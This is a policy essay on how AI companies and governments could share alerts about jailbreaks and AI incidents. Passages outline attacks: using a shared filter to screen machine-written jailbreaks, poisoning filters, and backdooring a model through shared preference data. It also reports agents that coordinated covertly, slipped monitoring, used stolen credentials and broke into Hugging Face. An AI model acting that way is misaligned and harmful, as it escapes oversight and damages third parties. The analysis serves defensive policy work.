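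Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat before retraining, partly to stop anyone from poisoning the filter. Companies that train their filters on each other's alerts would need a similar check. Without one, a hostile partner could send harmless prompts labelled as attacks, and the recipient's filter would start blocking honest customers.

Some filters need no example of the jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that learn from conversations an AI model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic used this approach to revise the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, rewriting the rules, generating new training data from them and retraining the filter. Because such rules describe the harm but not the trick that produces it, a company could send them to a partner at fairly low risk. Anthropic already publishes a long list of the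 hacking tasks its filter should block, such as writing ransomware, and criminals learn little from it.

Rules alone may not stop a trick that nobody has thought of, and new kinds of attack did get past the 2025 filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on Anthropic's improved version, which judges each answer together with the question. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious flaw, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. At the old filter's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious flaws. The result is encouraging, but even at the old rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the main tests fully broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

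After Amazon reported a jailbreak in June, Anthropic had a new filter ready by the end of the month and found that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had the full report, so this doesn't show that an outline would have been enough. Most of the evidence on filters also comes from companies that tested their own.

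Together, the results suggest that only one company or small team needs the full example of a truly new jailbreak. Everyone else could probably manage with the filter, or with rules for training their own.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Indicators can expose a lot about customers, though they reveal little about a jailbreak. Larkfield can't simply give a list of suspicious payment cards to Brackley, an invented rival, because some of the cards will belong to innocent people. Private matching lets the two companies find cards that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

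They could try exchanging cryptographic hashes of the card numbers. But card numbers follow a fixed format, so Brackley could compute the hash of every possible number and look up Larkfield's. A safer method has each company scramble both lists with its own secret number. Here is how it works with three cards each:

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each card into a starting number. Larkfield gets 6, 7 and 17. Brackley gets 7, 12 and 24.
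2. Larkfield raises each of its numbers to a secret power, 3, then divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. It sends Brackley the results: 28, 14 and 25.
3. Brackley does the same with its own secret power, 6, and sends Larkfield 8, 27 and 36.
4. Each company applies its secret power to the numbers it received, again keeping the remainder after dividing by 47. Larkfield's cards have now become 9, 42 and 18, and Brackley's have become 42, 37 and 32.
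5. The companies compare these final lists and find that 42 is on both.

The shared card ends up as 42 on both lists because raising 7 to the power 3 and then 6 gives the same result as raising it to the power 6 and then 3. Both companies kept the numbers in order, so Larkfield knows its second card matched and Brackley knows its first did. Anyone could undo the scrambling with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to reverse the scrambling.

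A match makes a weak suspicion much stronger. Suppose the two companies have a million honest customers in common and each wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If their mistakes are independent, only about 100 honest customers will be on both lists.

Private matching does much less against new attacks. It finds only what both companies already have, so if Larkfield alone has seen an attack, Brackley learns nothing. It also needs exact matches, which an attacker can avoid by using a new card or rewording a jailbreak. And a dishonest company can add guesses to its list to find out whether the other is watching a particular customer. Limiting how long the lists can be and how often they can be compared would make that harder.

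### Sending a tool or running the test

For a new jailbreak, Larkfield could give Brackley its trained filter, but this works only if the filter can run alongside Brackley's model. Part of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so another developer would have to retrain that part for its own model.

Anyone who has the filter's file can also test it as often as they like. An attacker could have an AI model write 100,000 possible jailbreaks, run them through the old and new versions of the filter, and keep those that only the new one blocks. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 work on an unprotected model, and the attacker keeps 9 of those along with 191 that don't work. About one in 22 of the jailbreaks kept would then work, compared with one in 10,000 of the original set. These figures are invented, but they show how an attacker could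 use a filter to find jailbreaks that nobody can read in its file. The attacker can also look for inputs that the new filter still misses.

Larkfield could keep the filter on its own computers and let Brackley send prompts to it. Larkfield could then limit the number of tests and investigate anyone who seemed to be probing the filter. But it would see what Brackley's customers were asking, which neither Brackley nor the customers would like. *Confidential computing* might help. It runs a program inside protected hardware that hides the data even from the machine's owner. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among the most important areas of work in AI security, as a way to protect things such as model files and data.

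A company could also hide the filter's decisions so that attackers couldn't tell what it had caught, but honest users may resent that. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards of a different kind, which weakened the model for people developing advanced AI. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

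Larkfield could also test Brackley's model and report only the score, for example that 14 of 200 jailbreaks worked. But Brackley hosts the model and can read every prompt in its logs, so the test would have to run somewhere that neither company could look inside. Brackley also couldn't tell from the score alone what to fix, so Larkfield would have to add rules or a filter and then test again.

A trusted public body could do the testing instead. Anthropic has promised to give the US government the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. The government's testers would still need dangerous examples, but Anthropic's competitors wouldn't.

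### What rivals could work on together

Some of these exchanges might be possible even between hostile countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research for four risks. Joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do damage, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

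| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries might push for standards that suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or research software | A partner might use them to build more dangerous AI |
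| Evaluation | Testing what models can do | The test methods might improve a rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate in, though they didn't rule out the others. So rivals could probably agree on a common format for alerts, since it would mostly record what both sides already knew.

Evaluation findings are harder to share safely because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. An alert that explains how testers drew out a dangerous ability could likewise help a rival improve its own model. Even the test questions could help, because someone who wanted that ability could use them to measure progress.

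Some protective techniques can be shared without revealing dangerous details. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is much harder to separate safety from general usefulness. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful in general. Suppose Larkfield finds a better way to collect these comparisons, and its model Heron learns to resist a family of jailbreaks as a result. Larkfield then considers telling a developer in a rival country about the method.

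The basic technique is public, so explaining it would reveal nothing new. But Larkfield's improvement might make other models more capable as well as safer, and a developer that is behind would probably gain the most. The comparisons could also expose secrets, because those about nerve agents might include answers Heron should never give. The rival could reverse the preferences and train a model to favour the harmful answers. If it sent its own comparisons in return, it could plant some that train Heron to obey a secret phrase.

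By these criteria, Larkfield shouldn't share the comparisons or the improved method. It could still tell the rival that the family of jailbreaks exists and send rules for what a model should refuse. The rival would have to work out its own training, which would take longer.

### Which warnings are safe, and how to check

A sender can usually leave out the dangerous details when recipients mainly need to know who is attacking or what to block. This is true of alerts about accounts that a criminal gang is using, and about jailbreaks similar enough to known ones that a filter or a set of rules will stop them.

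Some methods are harmless enough to send in full. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing their existing tools don't. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the severe Log4j flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

Withholding details is hardest when the recipient needs the method itself. A developer can't easily check whether its model will help someone design a virus by an unusual method unless it knows the method. Open-weight models are also difficult, because people who want to misuse one can remove its filter. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts may not be enough when one success could be disastrous, since someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. For these threats,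 the full method should go only to the few people who can repair the flaw or confirm the danger, and everyone else should get a warning without the details.

Before sending an alert, senders could test whether it helps defenders without revealing the dangerous method. They could give 20 teams of skilled testers the alert without its dangerous detail, and tell another 20 only that a problem exists. All the teams would have the same AI tools and a week to rebuild the method. If 12 teams succeeded with the alert and only 2 without it, the alert would still reveal most of the method. Separate teams of defenders would try to protect a system using the same alert, to check that it was still useful to them. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a related test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

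A good result would not prove that an alert was safe. Even if none of the 20 teams succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. That might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces spam, but not for one that helps someone make a nerve agent. For the most dangerous methods, testers would also have to use a harmless substitute, which might be easier or harder to rebuild than the real method. The result also holds only for the AI tools the teams had. A year later, someone with a better model might rebuild the method from the same alert, and the sender could no longer withdraw it.

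## Will those who discover a threat tell others?

A company may withhold an alert even after making it safe to send. Writing the alert takes engineers' time and may embarrass the company, while much of the benefit goes to others. Two economic models, both written with security-sharing bodies such as ISACs in mind, differ on whether companies will share anyway.

### Two models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that each choose how much to spend on security. A firm that receives information from another can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing can leave both better off. But the information a firm sends helps only the recipient, so unless something rewards sharing, each firm is tempted to take the other's information and send nothing back.

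Suppose an alert from Brackley saves Larkfield $5 million, and sending one costs Larkfield $2 million in staff time and embarrassment. The same figures apply to Brackley. The table gives Larkfield's gain first and Brackley's second, in millions of dollars.

| | Brackley shares | Brackley keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Larkfield keeps quiet** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

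Larkfield is $2 million better off if it keeps quiet, whatever Brackley does. Brackley reasons the same way, so both keep quiet and get nothing, when each could have had $3 million if both had shared.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to share. Suppose Brackley stops sharing for good once it notices that Larkfield has stopped, and let *δ* be the chance that the exchange lasts another round. Sharing is worth a total of 3/(1 − *δ*) to Larkfield, while keeping quiet is worth 5 only once. Sharing is the better choice if *δ* is at least 0.4. But a company that is hiding a jailbreak looks like one that hasn't found any, so Brackley may be slow to notice. If it takes five rounds, *δ* has to be at least 0.83.

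Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, assumed that two firms compete for customers, who buy more when they trust a product's security. A firm can then earn money by sharing information, but it loses customers if embarrassing information leaks. In this model, firms that share more also invest more in security. Sharing is worth most to large firms and to firms in industries where customers can easily switch products.

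If greater trust from customers is worth $3 million to a company that shares, the table changes.

| | Brackley shares | Brackley keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield shares** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Larkfield keeps quiet** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Larkfield is now $1 million better off if it shares, whatever Brackley does.

The leading AI companies are large and sell similar products, so the second model gives some reason for optimism. But its result depends on customers noticing that sharing makes products safer. A hospital can't tell whether Heron is safer because Larkfield exchanges jailbreaks with its rivals, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish figures that would help. Without the $3 million from customers, the payoffs are those in the first table, and silence is the better choice. Silence would also be the better choice if the expected legal cost were more than $1 million per alert.

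### Automated Indicator Sharing and the ISACs

Since 2016, CISA has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between companies and government agencies by computer. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that participation and volume had grown, but that the quality of the information had improved little and few participants sent indicators of their own. This fits the first model's prediction that many organisations will want to receive indicators but few will want to send them.

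The inspector general's 2024 audit, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information*, reported that the service's participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. This was mainly because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving its data into the system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A follow-up audit in 2025 found that volume had recovered to more than 10 million indicators in 2024, largely because of a few participants.

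When a few contributors can cause swings that large, the total is a poor measure of how willing most organisations are to share. It is also a poor measure of how useful the shared information is, since a million out-of-date network addresses may protect fewer people than one clear warning.

The ISACs put more effort into trust and advice. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, told a 2026 conference that in the early days of the ISAC for banks, members didn't want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The banks' ISAC made sharing easier, and once members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more". Names also help in the repeated version of the first model, because members can see who never contributes.

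Members also help one another directly. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large financial institution. Other members of the banking ISAC sent staff to help it restart. These are an ISAC leader's recollections, so they are weaker evidence than an audit, but they suggest that members value being able to get help from people they know, which an automatic feed doesn't offer. Pam Lindemoen of the retail sector's ISAC warned that if automation lowered the quality of alerts, members would lose trust in the ISACs themselves.

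### What the 2015 law protects

Four kinds of law can make a company hesitate to share what it knows about a threat. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses most of them for the information it covers.

| Area of law | What a company fears | What the 2015 Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Someone sues it for sharing, or a regulator punishes it for what it shared | Blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, and limits how regulators can use the information |
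| Antitrust | Officials treat an exchange between rivals as collusion | Exempts exchanges for cybersecurity purposes |
| Public records | A journalist or rival obtains the alert from a government agency | Exempts the information from disclosure |
| Export control | Explaining a method to a foreign engineer counts as an export | Has no specific exemption, and doesn't authorise sharing with foreign governments |

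The protection against lawsuits covers sharing and some monitoring of networks, but not the failure that the alert describes. If criminals steal a hospital's records through Heron, and Larkfield then shares the indicators, the hospital can't sue over the sharing but can still sue over the theft. The Act would probably not protect a report that Heron can help design a virus, because such a report is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure.

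Congress let the Act lapse on 1 October 2025, revived it that November, and has since extended it for only months at a time. The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026 and ends on 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). A lapse doesn't remove protection from information that companies have already shared, but it makes it hard for a lawyer to approve a new sharing agreement that will run for years.

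In mid-2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, an alliance of advisory councils in which officials and the operators of critical infrastructure can share information. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the alliance has four types of council and builds on an earlier partnership council. A power company can use the councils to raise a problem with CISA. But an agency can't create the immunity from lawsuits that Congress wrote into the 2015 Act, so ANCHOR-CI can't take the place of renewing the Act.

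### Who told whom about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Readers can reconstruct who knew what from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people knew | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Nobody outside the company, as far as OpenAI's report shows |
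| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–6 July | After a second alarm, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | JFrog, which makes the software behind that service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had found a break-in by AI agents but didn't know whose they were | The public and law enforcement |
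| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Hugging Face, which it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had left behind | Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in |
| 21 July | Both companies knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible | The public |

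By this account, OpenAI didn't yet know in the week after the attack that its agents had done it, so it wasn't hiding the attack from Hugging Face. Willison (2026) drew the same conclusion in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

The failure to share information within OpenAI did more damage. One team had noticed the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the agents were coordinating, or how much this mattered. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

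Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own statements.

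OpenAI was also slow to tell other defenders the details. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were demanding more information, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The following week, according to Fortune, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. In one update, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners.

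California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

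The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, but it also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report in which the company said its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Another AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a frank report gives a prosecutor more to quote. But if companies never had to answer for what they disclosed, they could escape responsibility by reporting it. A court could avoid both problems by holding a company responsible for the harm while counting a prompt report in its favour when setting the penalty.

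### What an alert system would have changed

An alert on 26 May would have come 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be a target, so the alert would have given the company little to act on. But other AI developers could have used the alert to check their own test environments. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

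The alarm on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI could have taken it without an outside channel, by requiring somebody with the authority to stop the test to review what the agents were doing. A duty to report such behaviour to a government might have had the same effect, by making staff decide how serious it was.

On 6 July, OpenAI followed coordinated disclosure by telling JFrog about the flaw its agents had used. Two days later the agents were back on the internet, and they went on to use a different flaw that nobody knew about. An alert about the agents themselves would have been more useful, because a warning about one flaw does little to restrain an attacker that can keep finding new ones.

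A shared system could also have saved time after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had found that name by 16 July and sent it to a clearing house that OpenAI was using, the two companies might have made the connection up to four days sooner. That could have mattered a great deal, because on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. The Frontier Model Forum's channel wouldn't have helped, because Hugging Face isn't a member.

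Hugging Face also needed help that week. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safeguards that couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. An alert system that had already verified its members' identities could have arranged such access on the first day.

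### What companies have promised to share

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* judged 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four questions were about information sharing.

| Question | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company belong to a forum or other mechanism for sharing? | 16 |
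| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does its forum share information about risks? | 7 |
| Does it share information with governments? | 2 |

All 16 companies passed the first question because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last, because they had agreements letting the institute test their models. Joining a consortium is therefore weak evidence that a company shares alerts. The results may also understate what companies do, since a company that shared alerts without saying so publicly would have failed.

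The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, reviews AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The Winter 2025 edition found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The institute called the use of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement unclear and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting the relevant government agencies.

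Companies' written safety plans are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 12 companies overall scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all the plans would have scored 54%. Many plans say that a company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". If a company promises to share alerts "as appropriate", nobody can show that it has broken that promise.

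### How experts ranked information sharing

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the ways to improve AI security. To draw up a list of proposals, Gekker and colleagues interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited. Fourteen people then rated the proposals for importance at a workshop. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each proposal would take, and researchers counted the projects already under way. The formula was

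cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The last term lowers the score of a crowded field, on the assumption that one more project there would add less.

The headline ranks combine three separate proposals.

| Original proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments give AI companies intelligence about threats | 46.75 | 0.14 |
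| Build an organisation for sharing, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Write protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The proposal for governments to tell companies what they know ranked second in importance, while the proposal for reporting protocols ranked high for cost-effectiveness. The proposal for a new organisation, which is what many people would picture when they hear "information sharing", ranked seventh in importance and did much worse on cost-effectiveness than the protocols. Protocols look like the better place to start, and any later organisation would need them anyway.

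Small changes in the ratings could alter the exact ranks. The raters used a five-point scale, but Gekker and colleagues counted a 4 as 10 points and a 5 as 100. If one of the 14 raters had changed a 4 to a 5, the average would have risen by 6.4 points. Two such changes would have moved the new organisation from seventh place to first.

### Matching the remedy to the silence

People fail to report threats for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, legal immunity would not have helped OpenAI's on-call staff recognise what the agents were doing.

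| Why nobody sends an alert | Remedy | Data that would show it works |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't recognise the danger | Rules on which signs must go to someone who can stop the work | Time from the first sign to that person's decision |
| The sender gains nothing | Membership that depends on contributing, with contributors' names visible to other members | Share of members whose alerts led someone else to act |
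| The sender fears lawsuits | Lasting legal protection for sharing, with liability for the harm itself left in place | Alerts sent with and without the protection |
| The sender wants to hide a failure | A legal duty to report, backed by audits | Share of the incidents found by auditors that the company had already reported |
| The sender doesn't know who is affected | A clearing house that matches indicators | Time for a test alert to reach the right engineer |

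Researchers could partly test the effect of legal protection by comparing the number of alerts that companies sent in October 2025, when the 2015 Act had lapsed, with the numbers from the months before and after. CISA's figures would be hard to interpret because a government shutdown disrupted the agency's work during the same weeks. Alerts between members of private ISACs would give a cleaner comparison.

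The number of reports can't show whether a duty to report is working, because a rise may mean that companies are more honest or that more is going wrong. Audits can show which. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, and auditors who search a random sample of its records find 20 incidents, of which it had reported 8. The company is reporting about 40% of its incidents, so the true total is around 100. If it reports 60 the next year and auditors again find that it had reported 40% of those in their sample, it is no more open than before, and its incidents have risen to about 150 a year.

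## Can rival states warn each other?

Although both companies are American, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed until 21 July to establish that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the United States had attacked them. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

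### From New York to Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, which their governments hadn't held for two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called that gap remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). By September, incidents with runaway agents had put AI on the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

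On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on AI chips, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

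Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later, and both governments then announced the channel, though their accounts emphasise different things.

| Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September, New York | The US proposed a way to notify each other of incidents | The two sides discussed issues "relating to AI" |
| 25–26 September, after the summit | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange *by* November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange *in* November, and a channel for incidents |
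| 10 November, Bessent's speech | A dialogue, exchanges on testing models, and a direct channel for serious incidents | Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the dialogue but not the channel |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump rejected global regulation of AI | Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control |

Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the Chinese text. The two texts are almost identical apart from the names and the timing. The difference in names matters little, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

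The Chinese government has said less about the channel since. The official report of Foreign Minister Wang Yi's press briefing on the visit covers his remarks on the AI dialogue and a joint effort to prevent misuse, but doesn't mention a channel (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Wang also said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about chip controls. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports on Bessent's speech and also omits the channel.

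Short news reports leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence that China has lost interest, though it does fit an older pattern. In the 2024 talks, China treated AI mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, while the United States focused on national security and managing risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

In Shenzhen, the leaders pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account summarised in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting includes Xi's remarks on human control. Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of these accounts mentions that the channel had opened.

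### What the agreement leaves open

The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist. They have published almost nothing about how it would work.

| Question | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones | Any definition of serious |
| Who answers? | Bessent and He led the preparatory talks | The offices that would send and receive messages |
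| How fast? | "Promptly" | A time limit, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| What detail does a message contain? | Nothing | Everything |
| Do companies take part? | Nothing | Whether they can send or receive messages, or must help |
| Does the channel work yet? | They agreed to establish it | An opening date, a test or a first use |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out the first and fourth gaps as soon as the White House published its statement. Six weeks later, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, while *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) described it as still in development.

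Bessent's speech narrowed the scope a little. The September proposal covered any AI incident that could affect national security, but in November Bessent spoke of each nation alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That wording works when a government knows its companies have lost control of an AI system, but it doesn't help a victim that, like Hugging Face at first, doesn't know whose agents have broken in. It's unclear, too, who should send the warning when a criminal in one country misuses an open-weight model from the other. A rule allowing either country to ask the other "Is this yours?" would cover both cases.

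Choosing who answers a warning may be hard. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Those talks produced modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The contacts made there disappeared when the US administration changed (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). A channel that depends on Bessent and He could disappear in the same way, and a permanent duty office would be more likely to last.

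### The case for a channel

Supporters in both countries worry most about mistaking an accident for an attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from aisafetychina, quotes a Tsinghua scholar who gives the same warning about malfunctioning AI systems. The scholar considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, including a way to communicate about incidents.

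Some dangers also threaten both countries. The Tsinghua centre gives the example of small groups using AI to develop biological weapons, which neither government wants. Bessent similarly said in New York that the two leading AI powers should have common goals and recognise common threats.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need to talk regularly before a crisis. Officials who have exchanged many routine messages will know what a normal one looks like and whom to ask when they don't understand one.

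### The case against

Edelman, who has taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, supports such talks. But in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says they rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Without trust, a government has to consider that a warning may be a lie.

Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. If Washington would send that message after 80% of accidents, and after 20% of attacks as a cover story, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to

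(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

If Washington would also send the warning after 80% of attacks, the chance stays at 50% and China has learned nothing. (All these figures are invented.) A warning is more convincing if it contains something an attacker wouldn't want to give away, such as a way to stop the agent.

Even an honest American warning shows China what American models can do, a kind of risk Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. China may worry just as much that its own warnings would reveal which of its networks an agent has entered.

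Another objection is that nobody will answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that calls on an existing hotline to China had rung in an empty room for hours. American officials say their Chinese counterparts object to hotlines for a different reason, comparing them to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. On this view, the American military would take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China if a telephone call could always defuse a confrontation. The comparison fits military patrols better than AI accidents, since few companies would test an agent less carefully because two governments had a hotline.

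### Will a government report its own accident?

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it came into force that October.

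The convention specifies most of what the US-China agreement leaves open. A state must report an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The state then sends further information, such as the weather and the likely path of the release, as it becomes available. Every member names a contact who must be reachable at all times. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which probably made it easier for the nuclear powers to join.

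Even so, governments don't always admit to nuclear accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members for an explanation, but none reported an accident that could have caused it. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied that its facilities were the source. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the duty to report didn't apply.

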